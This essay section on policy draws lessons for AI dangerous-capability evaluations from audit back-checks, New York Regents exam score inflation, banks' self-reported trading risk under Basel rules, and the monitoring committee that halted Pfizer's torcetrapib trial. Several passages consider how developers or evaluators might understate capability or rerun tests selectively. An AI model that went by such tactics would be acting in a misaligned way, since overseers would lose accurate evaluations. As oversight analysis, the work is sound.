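Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a chimney gives off a definite amount of particulates, which a second team can cheaply measure again. Outsiders can check a benchmark score in a fairly similar way if they can run the same questions with the same prompts on the same model. This could catch a developer that ran a test three times and reported the lowest score.

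A judgement that a model could "substantially help" someone build a weapon is much harder to back-check than a pollution reading. Even a large laboratory trial can leave the answer unclear, as Anthropic's did. Two honest teams can also disagree widely because one is better at elicitation, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo. Gujarat's pay formula would have penalised the less skilled team as though it had reported carelessly.

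Paying AI evaluators for agreement could do further harm. If two teams used the same weak methods, they would both earn the bonus for agreeing on a wrong result. An evaluator who suspected that the usual tests understated a model's ability would lose money by looking harder. Tests set only a lower bound on ability, so a fairer rule would not penalise an evaluator merely for finding more ability than a second team did.

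Detecting misreporting also takes many comparisons, because pollution varies from day to day and a single mismatch between an audit and a back-check proves little. Duflo and colleagues could see the pattern because they had more than 500 matched pairs of readings just from plants under the old rules. The leading AI developers release a few major models a year and change their tests between them, so back-checks of their evaluations would produce fewer comparable pairs.

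The incentives also differ in size. Random assignment removes the easy way to reward a lenient auditor, and back-checks raise the bribe an auditor would want for taking the risk, but a plant can still offer one. The plants in Gujarat were small or medium-sized, each with less than about $2 million of capital, and for many of them the bribe may have been too high. An AI developer facing months of delay has far more to spend on winning over an evaluator, legally or illegally.

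## Teachers marking exams near the pass line

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, estimate that between 2004 and 2010 high school teachers in New York City inflated more than 40% of the exam scores that would otherwise have fallen just short of a pass. Nobody has shown that the teachers gained anything by doing this, whereas the auditors in Gujarat had a financial reason to report that a plant was within the limit.

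### The Regents examinations

New York State has set Regents examinations since 1878. During the study, pupils had to pass five of them to graduate from high school: English, maths, science, American history and global history. Scores ran from 0 to 100, and a pupil needed at least 65 in all five for the standard diploma. At first, 55 was enough for a lesser diploma, but the state withdrew that option for most pupils who started high school in 2008 or later.

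Teachers at the pupil's own school marked the papers, including essays and other open questions that call for judgement. They converted the raw marks into a final score with a chart that pupils did not have. In maths and science, the state required different teachers to mark the open questions again if a paper scored between 60 and 64, and principals could order the same for scores from 50 to 54. Teachers did not have to re-mark papers that had just passed.

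### Counting the scores that moved

Nobody knows what each paper would have scored with an impartial marker, so Dee and colleagues looked at how the scores were distributed. With 1.6 million papers, the number of pupils at each score should change smoothly from one score to the next, but it jumped at the pass lines. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, where Dee works, pupils were five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history. Pupils could not have aimed for exactly 65 without the conversion chart. Retakes do not explain the jump either, because the study counted only first attempts.

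The researchers first set aside the scores that a marker might plausibly have changed. In maths and science these ran from 60 to 65. In English and history they went a few points higher, because one extra mark on an essay typically added four points to the final score. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to the remaining scores and used it to predict how many pupils would have landed on the ones they had set aside. If $F_s$ is the actual share of pupils with score $s$ and $\hat F_s$ is the predicted share, the share of papers that markers inflated is

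$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_{\text{just below the line}} (\hat F_s - F_s) + \sum_{\text{at or just above it}} (F_s - \hat F_s)\right].$$

The first sum is the number of papers missing from below the pass line, and the second is the number of extra papers at or above it. Both estimate how many papers markers moved across the line, so averaging them reduces the noise. Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 papers between 60 and 64 but there are only 560, and 440 more papers than predicted score 65. Markers would then have inflated 44% of the near misses.

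The real result was roughly the same, with markers inflating 5.7% of all papers and 43.9% of those within reach of a pass. As a check, high-stakes tests for younger pupils in the city, which the state marked centrally, showed no jump at the pass line. The method detects only extra leniency at the line, because the curve stays smooth if a teacher is equally generous to everyone.

### What stopped it

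The New York State Comptroller's *Oversight of Scoring Practices on Regents Examinations* reported that the Education Department's own reviews had found significant errors, which tended to inflate scores, and that the department had done little about them. Chalkbeat's *Oversight of Regents scoring has serious flaws, state audit finds* (2009) quotes the education commissioner promising to carry out the audit's recommendations. The following June, teachers still inflated well over half of the scores just below the pass line.

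In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* published an exposé, and that May the state barred schools from re-marking papers that had narrowly failed. The city then began sending papers to central sites, where teachers from other schools marked them. About half of the city's high schools took part in a pilot in June 2012, and every high school had switched by June 2013. The table shows the share of papers just short of 65 that markers inflated to a pass. By then, the 65 line decided graduation for nearly every pupil.

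| June exams | Rules | Pilot schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school marks; re-marking allowed | 73% | 62% |
| 2011 | Own school marks; no re-marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | No re-marking; central marking for pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013 | No re-marking; central marking for all | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The 2012 figures are good evidence that central marking removed most of what was left, because the rate hardly changed at the schools that had not yet switched. The ban on re-marking probably caused much of the fall in 2011, but the newspapers had just exposed the practice, and some teachers may have stopped because they knew people were watching. No school had central marking while re-marking was still allowed, so the study cannot show whether central marking would have been enough on its own.

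### What happened to the pupils

The reforms also let the researchers estimate how inflated scores affected pupils. They compared the change in outcomes for pupils near the pass line, whose scores teachers no longer inflated, with the change for pupils well above it, who had never needed a higher score to pass.

An inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating within four years by about 17 percentage points. It also lowered the chance of taking the courses for an advanced diploma by about 10 points, apparently because pupils who should have failed did not go back and learn the basics. The second estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero.

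Of the pupils who failed because teachers stopped inflating their scores, roughly half retook the exam, passed and graduated as normal. About 23% never passed but would not have graduated anyway. Another 17% missed a diploma that an inflated score would have got them. About 10% retook the exam and went on to more advanced courses than they would otherwise have taken, so inflating their scores may have held them back. A teacher marking a paper at 64 could easily picture the pupil failing, but couldn't foresee that the pupil might take an advanced course two years later.

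### Looking for a motive

Pressure on schools does not appear to explain the inflation. Under a federal law, high schools were judged partly on their Regents results from 2002, and New York City later used the results to grade its schools from A to F. Teachers inflated about 60% of near misses before either system existed and 42% once both were in place. They inflated 44% at schools that had missed their federal target, the same as at schools that had met it.

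Money doesn't seem to explain the inflation either. In a randomised experiment between 2007 and 2010, some schools could earn up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included Regents pass rates. Teachers at those schools inflated 41% of near misses, compared with 44% at the control schools. However, the bonuses had no effect on attendance or achievement, so they may have been too weak to change anyone's behaviour.

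Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers probably wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing, though they admit they cannot prove it. Some of their other results fit this explanation. As the state phased out the 55 pass mark, inflation at 55 declined and inflation at 65 grew. Within the same school, pupils with a record of bad behaviour or frequent absence got less help than others with similar scores, which suggests that teachers were considering the individual pupil. The practice also depended on who was marking, since a school's earlier rate of inflation in a subject predicted its later rate if the same teachers stayed, but hardly at all if they had all left.

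Teachers inflated 37% of near misses on optional exams in subjects such as physics and chemistry, where failing could keep a pupil from earning an advanced diploma but not from graduating. Evidently the consequence did not have to be severe for teachers to inflate a score. Some of this may have been habit, since teachers who were used to finding a missing point on compulsory exams could easily do the same on optional ones.

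If sympathy was the motive, an evaluator with nothing to gain may still skew a result when the consequence seems disproportionate. In the toy model, such an evaluator loses nothing by declaring a crossing, so $D$ is zero and any suspicion is enough to declare one. But suppose the declaration causes other people a loss of $C$, and the evaluator gives that loss a weight of $w$. Then $D = wC$. With $C = 100$, $w = 0.18$ and $qF = 20$, the evaluator needs to be 90% confident before declaring a crossing, despite having no personal stake.

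Evaluators can therefore have reasons of conscience not to declare a crossing as well as to declare one. Karnofsky doubted that declaring one in the grey zone would do the public much good, and someone with no connection to Anthropic could think the same about a model that is one point over a threshold and faces months of delay. Nobody has shown that such sympathy has changed an AI finding, but changing who pays the evaluator would not remove it.

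### Chicago, where incentives did matter

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) studied a cruder kind of interference in Chicago's elementary schools. Pupils took a machine-scored multiple-choice test, so teachers who wanted higher scores had to change the answer sheets or give pupils the answers.

Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of this in results from 1993 to 2000. One was a class whose scores jumped in one year and then rose very little, or fell, in the next, because the pupils had not learned the material. The other was an odd pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of consecutive questions, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Either sign can appear without cheating, and in most classrooms the two were only weakly related. But in the classrooms with the strangest answers, suspicious jumps in scores were far more common than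 expected from that weak relation, and Jacob and Levitt counted the excess as cheating.

By this method's estimate, teachers or administrators cheated in about 4 to 5% of classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because the method caught fewer than 60% of cases when the researchers tested it by altering six answers for half the pupils in a class.

In 2002 the school system let the researchers retest more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions. The classes they most suspected had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year, about twice the city average, but on the retest the gain shrank to 12.6. Classes with large gains and normal answers, which probably had good teachers, kept all of their reading gain and most of their maths gain. This strongly supports the method, because the researchers had identified the suspect classes before the retest.

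Cheating in Chicago also increased when the stakes rose. From 1996 the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it could eventually replace their staff. It also began holding back pupils in certain grades who scored too low. In low-achieving classrooms, each policy raised the rate of cheating on a given test by roughly 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 1.1%. High-achieving classrooms, which were unlikely to miss the cutoffs, showed no significant change.

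Sympathy may explain part of this increase, because the rule on holding pupils back threatened the pupils and did not directly affect teachers' pay. But self-interest clearly played a part too. Teachers who cheated were less likely to alter the answers of pupils whose scores did not count in the official results. They cheated most for pupils in the second-lowest quarter nationally, where a few extra points could lift a pupil above the norm that decided probation.

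The two cities differ partly because the teachers did different things. Altering an answer sheet is plain fraud, and few teachers did it. Finding another point in an essay is easy to justify, and no significant group of New York schools did it at a rate near zero. An AI evaluator who invented a score would be doing something like altering an answer sheet, while deciding that a partial answer does not count, or that a model's help is not "substantial", is closer to marking an essay. If the comparison holds, penalties for fraud will deter evaluators from inventing scores but do little about these judgment calls.

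### Re-marking only the failures

New York's rule sent maths and science papers back to the markers only if they had narrowly failed. A rule like this biases the results even when every marker is honest.

Suppose that 100 papers are really worth 64 and another 100 are worth 66, with a pass line of 65. Each marking is equally likely to be two points too low, exactly right or two points too high. After one marking, a third of the weaker papers pass by luck and a third of the stronger ones fail. The errors cancel out, so the right number of papers, 100, pass.

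Now suppose that the school re-marks only the failures and lets the second mark stand. About 22 more of the weaker papers pass, and so do about 22 more of the stronger ones. The total rises to 144, including 56 papers that are really worth only 64. In general, a paper that has a chance $f$ of passing on one marking now has a chance of

$$1 - (1-f)^2.$$

If the school re-marked all 200 papers and used the second marks, about 100 would pass again.

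Honest re-marking can't explain what happened in New York, though. It would have spread the papers it raised over several scores above the line, as in the example, but in maths and science nearly all the extra papers scored exactly 55 or 65. Inflation was also somewhat higher in English and history, where the state did not require re-marking. Dee and colleagues accept that one could call this correcting errors, but teachers corrected only errors that hurt a pupil, and stopped once the pupil had passed.

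AI policies can contain the same asymmetry. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework allowed the company to run more precise tests after a model crossed a threshold, while a model that stayed below it by luck would not get that extra scrutiny. Exam marks can be too high or too low, but capability tests mostly understate what a model can do, so a low score needs repeating more than a high one. The back-checks in Gujarat avoided the problem because the researchers chose the readings at random. An AI developer could avoid it by deciding, before it sees any scores, how many times to run each test and how to combine the results.

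## Banks that measure their own risk under automatic penalties

Bank regulators have mostly let banks measure their own risk, whereas New York could take exam papers away from the teachers who wanted pupils to pass. Outsiders cannot assess the risks inside a large bank at a reasonable cost. Each bank therefore models how much its trading could lose, and the model's output determines how much capital the bank must hold. An AI developer that tests its own model for dangerous capabilities is in a similar position, which makes banking a closer parallel than pollution audits or exams.

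Capital here means shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders suffer any. Raising it is expensive for banks, especially just after large losses, when investors are wary.

### Value-at-risk and the three zones

A bank's value-at-risk, or VaR, is a loss that its trading should exceed only rarely. If the one-day VaR at 99% confidence is $10 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three times a year. To calculate VaR, the bank estimates how much prices move and how closely they move together, usually from the past one to three years of data. It has a lot of freedom in making these estimates.

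Regulators can check a bank's VaR by *back-testing*. They compare each day's VaR with what the bank then gained or lost, and count the "exceptions", the days on which the loss was larger than the VaR. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, tied capital requirements to this count in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). A bank's required capital for trading risk was normally three times its ten-day VaR, but the multiplier rose if the bank had too many exceptions in the latest 250 trading days.

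| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model has at least this many | Chance for a model that covers only 97% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | – | – |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 10.8% | 87.2% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 4.1% | 76.3% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% | 62.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.4% | 47.6% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 33.7% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

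The last two columns show why the Basel Committee rejected a single threshold. A regulator who rejected every model with five or more exceptions would wrongly reject about one accurate model in nine. Raising the threshold to ten would almost eliminate that error, but more than three-quarters of the models with 97% coverage would then be accepted.

The yellow zone therefore covers ambiguous results, and the burden of proof is on the bank. The multiplier goes up unless the bank can show that its model is sound, for example by back-testing parts of its business separately or by explaining each exception. In the red zone, the Committee wanted the increase to be "automatic and non-discretionary" except in extraordinary circumstances, such as a sudden change in how markets behave, which can cause many exceptions for the same reason even when the model is accurate.

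### What a bank saves by understating its risk

Suppose a bank's daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, and its true one-day VaR is $10 million, but it reports $8 million. Banks typically convert a one-day VaR to a ten-day VaR by multiplying it by the square root of ten.

| | Honest report | Report 20% too low |
|---|---|---|
| One-day VaR | $10 million | $8 million |
| Ten-day VaR | $31.6 million | $25.3 million |
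| Capital at a multiplier of 3 | $95 million | $76 million |
| Expected exceptions in 250 days | 2.5 | 7.8 |

The bank saves $19 million of capital at once, but the exceptions occur over the following year. If there are eight, its multiplier rises to 3.75 and its requirement to $95 million, which is what an honest bank would have held from the start. The penalty ends the saving but does not make up for the months when the bank held too little capital, because the Committee set the increases to be roughly large enough to bring a faulty model back up to the 99% standard.

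The bank has about a one-in-ten chance of staying in the green zone and keeping the whole saving, and about a one-in-four chance of reaching the red zone, where it would need $101 million. Averaged over all the possible counts, its later requirement is about $93 million, slightly less than it would need if it reported honestly. The multiplier alone therefore gives this bank no reason to be honest. Any deterrence has to come from the closer scrutiny that begins in the yellow zone, or from the threat that supervisors will stop the bank using its own model.

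Correcting an understated VaR can even require more capital than continuing to understate it. If the bank raised its VaR to the correct $10 million after eight exceptions, the higher multiplier would apply to that figure, and the bank would need $119 million in capital until the old exceptions dropped out of the count or its supervisor lowered the multiplier.

The Basel Committee has since replaced VaR with expected shortfall as the basis for capital, in the version of its *Internal models approach* (2020) effective from January 2023. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst days, whereas VaR marks only where those days begin. Banks still have flexibility in designing the model, but they must calibrate expected shortfall to a period of market stress, so a few calm years can no longer make a portfolio look safe. The three zones remain, with yellow renamed amber. The multiplier now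 runs from 1.50 to 2.00, so the largest penalty is still an increase of one third.

### Understatement when capital was scarce

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks make this trade. They collected the VaR figures and exceptions that 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe disclosed between 2002 and 2013, which gave them 497 quarterly observations. They checked whether a bank had more exceptions in the quarter after its equity, the shareholders' stake, was low.

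Exceptions suit this question because their number should not depend on how much risk a bank takes. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, and its losses should still exceed that VaR on one day in a hundred. Begley and colleagues also controlled for lasting differences between banks and for market shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter.

When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 per quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, that increase corresponds to understating VaR by about 20%, as in the example above.

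Banks that were unprepared for the financial crisis may have both lost capital and had bad models, which could explain the result without bad incentives. To separate the two explanations, the study compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. A bank in the yellow zone is already under extra scrutiny, so it has less to lose from another exception than a bank just inside the green zone. Banks on the yellow side had 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, against 0.28 on the green side, and low equity also mattered more on the yellow side.

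I find this test less convincing than the main result. Only 24 observations were on the yellow side, and banks with many recent exceptions are likely to include those with the worst models. However, there was no comparable effect at false thresholds set at other points, which supports the finding.

The finding also comes mostly from the crisis. In the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same shortfall in equity was associated with 4.35 extra exceptions. When the researchers excluded mid-2007 through 2009 and kept their full controls, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Between 2002 and 2006, banks averaged only 0.09 exceptions a quarter, while an accurate model would produce about 0.63, so if anything they were overstating their risk. Begley and colleagues suggest that banks may have been this cautious partly because they wanted to stay in the green zone.

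In the toy model's terms, scarce capital raised $D$, the immediate cost of an honest report, while the later penalty stayed the same. The researchers propose making the penalty depend on how scarce capital was when the bank reported. They also suggest comparing each bank's exceptions with that quarter's average across all banks, because a market shock should increase exceptions at every bank, and a bank with many more than its peers is more suspect.

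How the banks did it is less clear, because the researchers could not see inside the models. A bank's VaR normally rises after markets have been volatile. It rose less at banks with low equity. This suggests but does not prove that these banks were choosing convenient assumptions about volatility.

In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) found the same pattern in lending. They studied syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to one borrower and each estimates the risk. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, particularly on large, risky and opaque loans. The banks were judging the same borrowers, so differences in their loans cannot easily explain the gap.

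### A law against waiting

In the United States, Congress had been more worried about supervisors who knew a bank was in trouble but did too little. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. Supervisors had wide discretion and preferred to work with banks informally, and in about half the cases neither the capital nor the underlying problem improved. The GAO judged that supervisors could and should have acted more strongly in 37 cases, and called for a "tripwire system" that would force them to.

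Congress passed such a law the same year. Under *prompt corrective action*, supervisors sort banks into five categories by capital and must take more severe action as a bank falls into lower categories. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the limits then in force. The table leaves out a third ratio, which works the same way.

| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital as a share of all assets | Main consequence |
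|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Stricter measures |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Closure, generally within 90 days |

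A bank drops into a lower category if it misses any one of the limits. Supervisors can put off the closure only if the bank's main regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, both agree and record why another course would cost the insurance fund less. The closure is close to an automatic pause, except that it is expected to be permanent.

### Prompt closures and large losses

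The rule had its first serious test after 2007. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), a review by the inspectors general of the FDIC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, found that supervisors had generally done what the rule required and had closed critically undercapitalised banks promptly. The rule also limited supervisors' earlier habit of giving failing banks more time, and helped to stop those banks from taking reckless risks to recover their capital.

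The automatic penalties did not save the insurance fund much money. Between the start of 2006 and September 2010, the GAO counted 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest capital categories. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the fund money. Only 30 were open and free of serious trouble at the end of the period.

The GAO compared these banks with another 25 that failed without ever falling into those categories. The median loss was 27.7% of assets at banks that had gone through the process and 29.1% at those that had not. After allowing for the banks' condition, the GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

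The comparison covers only banks that failed, so it leaves out any that the rule kept from failing. FDIC officials told the GAO that banks often hold more capital than the law requires to stay clear of the limits. If so, some of the benefit occurred at banks that never entered the process. Regulators also valued the 90-day deadline. They said it led to higher bids because it gave possible buyers time to inspect a failing bank.

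Both reviews attributed much of the poor result to Congress's choice of capital as the measure. Capital is what remains of a bank's assets after subtracting its debts, so a bad loan reduces it only when the bank recognises the loss. Suppose a hypothetical bank has $100 million in assets and $92 million in debts. Borrowers stop paying on $13 million of its loans, and the bank will eventually recover half of that. Until it writes the loans down, it reports equity of 8% and counts as well capitalised. Once it records the $6.5 million loss, its equity drops to 1.6%, which takes it past three intermediate categories and into the lowest one, where supervisors generally have to close a bank within 90 days.

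Almost half of the failed banks that went through the process had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. The inspectors general noted that reported capital could be inaccurate because asset values were falling or because a bank was slow to recognise its losses. The trigger therefore came late partly because banks controlled the capital figure that set it off.

More than 80% of the failed banks had already been on a supervisory watch list, for over a year on average. Yet the GAO found that in many cases supervisors took no enforcement action until the last days before the bank failed or fell below the capital limits. The inspectors general judged supervisors less harshly, finding that they had usually issued formal orders before a bank became undercapitalised, though after its finances had begun to decline. The law required supervisors to act promptly only once a bank fell below the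 capital limits, so they could still be slow before then.

Both reviews recommended considering earlier triggers based on other measures, such as the quality of a bank's loans. The GAO showed that such measures could have helped, since unpaid loans had been growing much faster since 2006 at the banks that later failed than at healthy ones. A rise of one standard deviation in unpaid loans increased a bank's chance of failing within a year from 2.8% to 7.8%. The GAO acknowledged that a more sensitive trigger would also produce more false alarms.

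Unpaid loans predicted bank failure well when no automatic penalty depended on them. Such a penalty would give banks more reason to classify doubtful loans as sound, which could make unpaid loans a less reliable predictor, as Goodhart's law suggests.

### Two supervisors for the same bank

Reported loan quality seems to depend on who examines the bank. In the United States, state and federal supervisors take turns examining many banks, usually switching every 12 or 18 months. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare how the two rated the same banks between 1996 and 2010. The schedule was set in advance, so the timing of federal exams did not depend on how well a bank was doing.

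Examiners give each bank a score from 1, the best, to 5. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's score about twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed these downgrades by raising scores more often. The gap was widest in scores for management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgement. Banks also reported more unpaid loans and higher capital ratios under federal supervision. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that the tougher examiners made banks correct their books and their behaviour.

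State supervisors were more lenient where local unemployment was high, and where their agencies had less money and fewer skilled staff. The researchers found no support for the idea that examiners are lenient with banks because they hope to work for them. Like the New York teachers, some supervisors may have been thinking about the people a harsh result would hurt.

States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, which suggests that the state examiners' leniency was not justified by better knowledge of their banks. Bad local economies could have caused both the failures and the leniency, but a bank was also more likely to fail later if its own two supervisors had differed more widely.

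State regulators disputed the study. In American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, one critic complained of "a bias", and the article noted that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system, whose examiners came out well in the study. The fixed rotation is a good answer to the charge that the comparison was unfair, but the ratings are confidential, so few outsiders could repeat the analysis.

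Automatic rules limited delay once a bank had reported a bad enough figure, but the bank and its examiner still determined that figure, knowing what it would trigger. Neither official review measured whether the 1991 law made banks slower to admit losses. The evidence on trading risk suggests that a capital rule can increase the pressure to understate risk, because banks' figures became less reliable when a higher figure would have cost them most.

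A bank has less room to mislead than an AI developer would have, because its VaR can be checked against trading results every trading day. Yet even 250 results a year do not cleanly separate an accurate risk model from a poor one. After a developer reports that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability, months may pass without any event that could prove the report wrong.

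## A drug trial stopped by a mortality limit set in advance

In a large drug trial, the company with the most to lose usually doesn't see the results until an independent committee has acted on them, whereas a bank sees its own trading figures first and has the chance to adjust them in its favor. In December 2006, an independent committee told Pfizer, then the world's largest drug maker, that more patients were dying with its most promising experimental drug than without it. Pfizer abandoned the drug the same day.

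### Eighty-two deaths against fifty-one

The drug, torcetrapib, raised HDL, or "good" cholesterol, and cardiologists hoped it would prevent heart attacks. Pfizer paid for a trial called ILLUMINATE to test whether it did. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, report that they enrolled 15,067 patients, all of whom took atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010), 7,533 patients, chosen at random, also took torcetrapib, and the other 7,534 took a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which. The researchers planned to follow the patients for an average of four and a half years.

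After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, by 25%. These were the measures it was meant to improve, so a limit based on cholesterol would not have stopped the trial.

An independent board compared deaths in the two groups every month, and heart attacks, strokes and other outcomes every quarter (Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology, *Pfizer Halts CV Drug Trial*, 2006). Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006) gives the limit for deaths as a p-value of 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large only 1% of the time. In late October the board told Pfizer that the trial could continue. On 1 December the board counted 82 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the other.

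A simple calculation shows how close this was to the limit. If the drug had no effect, each death would be about equally likely to fall in either group, and the difference, measured in standard errors, would be

$$\frac{82 - 51}{\sqrt{82 + 51}} \approx 2.69.$$

A p-value of 0.01 corresponds to 2.58 standard errors, so the difference was over the limit. If one of the 82 deaths had occurred in the other group, the difference would have been 2.51 standard errors, just under the limit. The board's own statistical test may have differed slightly from this one. Heart failure and other problems were also more common with torcetrapib, so the board had evidence beyond the deaths.

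Berenson (2006) reconstructs the events in *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer*. On Thursday 30 November, Pfizer's chief executive told investors that torcetrapib could be one of the most important developments in heart disease for decades. The board met the next day. At 7 a.m. on Saturday, Pfizer's chief scientist learned that the board wanted the trial stopped, and before 11 a.m. the company's executives had agreed. By the afternoon Pfizer was telling hospitals on three continents to take patients off the drug. Shortly after 9 p.m. it announced the end of the whole programme.

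Pfizer lost its investment, which Berenson put at nearly $1 billion. CBS News reported the company's own estimate of about $800 million. Pfizer also lost its intended replacement for Lipitor (atorvastatin), which brought in $13 billion a year and would soon lose patent protection. The company's market value fell by $21 billion, according to The New York Sun's *Pfizer Shares Fall 11% on Failure Of Cholesterol Drug*.

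### What Pfizer could not see

Pfizer had reacted differently to bad news that it could see. In October it had released early results in which torcetrapib raised blood pressure slightly. It called them a "very early snapshot" and denied that they changed the outlook for the drug's effect on the heart. Pfizer may have been sincere, and nobody has shown that blood pressure caused the deaths. In ILLUMINATE, patients whose blood pressure rose least died more often. But Pfizer had no chance to explain away the deaths, because according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007), nobody at the company had access to the data before 2 December. The total number of deaths was lower than expected, so only someone who could compare the two groups would have noticed a problem.

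The board was a *data monitoring committee*, a small group of doctors and statisticians who review a trial's results while it is still running. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out how these committees should work in a draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). The draft, which the FDA still listed as not in effect in July 2026, would replace the agency's final guidance, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006).

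Under the draft, the committee agrees on a written charter before anyone analyses the results, and ideally before the first patient joins. The charter sets out when the committee meets, which analyses it will see and who else may see them. Outside statisticians compare the groups, and the committee discusses the comparison in a closed session. The FDA treats results as unblinded even if the groups are labelled only "A" and "B", because a reader could guess which is which.

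The sponsor, the company responsible for the trial, may attend an open session on matters such as recruitment. Afterwards it may receive only a sentence saying that the trial should continue as designed. It therefore cannot tell whether the committee found nothing unusual or the trial came within one death of the limit, and it has no finding to dispute.

The arrangement resembles the one that failed in Gujarat in that sponsors help choose the committee and pay its members. Pfizer had hired the board that ended its drug. But the FDA's draft says that members should have no other continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. It also recommends that the charter require an explanation to the FDA if a member is removed. A lenient committee would also probably be detected, because the trial's records show who died in each group, and the FDA can request the minutes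 and the data behind each analysis. In the toy model's terms, $D$ is small for the committee and $q$ is close to one. A member who hopes to serve on other committees may still have some reason to please sponsors.

The FDA warns that defining independence too strictly would exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, since many of them have worked with a sponsor in their field. Its solution is to let the sponsor's experts explain the trial to the committee without seeing the comparison between treatment groups.

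### A recommendation that Pfizer could have refused

In ILLUMINATE, the committee recommended stopping and Pfizer made the decision, so the trial had no automatic pause. Committees may also recommend changing the dose, excluding some patients or suspending treatment until they have resolved a particular uncertainty. Suspending treatment is the nearest equivalent to pausing an AI model. The FDA's guidance is not binding, and US rules require a committee only for certain emergency trials in which patients cannot give consent.

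But Pfizer could not have refused quietly. The FDA's draft says that a sponsor must investigate a safety recommendation like this one as potentially reportable to the agency. The committee and the trial's leading doctors also knew about the deaths. If Pfizer had sold the drug, it might have faced lawsuits like those against Merck over its painkiller Vioxx. By the time the executives met on Saturday morning, continuing the trial would have been very hard to defend.

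Committees also usually treat their limits as guides. Applied Clinical Trials, a trade publication, calls them "monitoring guidelines". Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials* reports that the FDA's final guidance on adaptive trials, which can be changed as results come in, also allows a committee to depart from the planned rule. One reason is that a single limit cannot cover everything that matters. If a drug increased one side effect but appeared to save lives, the committee would want firmer evidence of harm before stopping the trial. It might also stop before the limit is reached if it learned that a similar drug had failed.

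This leaves room for the kind of judgement that distorted results in other fields, but the people making it here lose little whether the trial stops or continues. The limit still helps, because a board that continued past it would have to justify doing so. One case isn't enough to tell how much the written limit contributed to the decision, and the board might well have stopped the trial over 31 extra deaths even without a limit.

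### The problem with repeated looks

The more often a committee checks for a difference, the more likely it is to find one by chance. Suppose a drug has no effect, and the committee tests for a difference at the 5% level. A single test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Five tests on separate data would give at least one false alarm about 23% of the time. In a trial, each test includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to be similar, and the chance of at least one false alarm in five tests is about 14%.

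Statisticians can bring the total back to about 5% by making each test stricter. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a popular method in 1979, in which the limit is very strict at first and loosens as data accumulate. For three equally spaced looks, the limit at look $k$ is

$$z_k = 2.004\sqrt{\frac{3}{k}}$$

standard errors.

| Look | Share of the data | Limit, in standard errors | Equivalent p-value |
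|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One third | 3.47 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | Two thirds | 2.45 | 0.014 |
| 3 | All | 2.00 | 0.045 |

A committee can stop early only for an overwhelming result, and the final test is barely stricter than it would have been without the earlier looks at the data. This method controls the chance of a false alarm only if the committee settles on it in advance. Adding a look because the latest figures seem promising raises that chance again.

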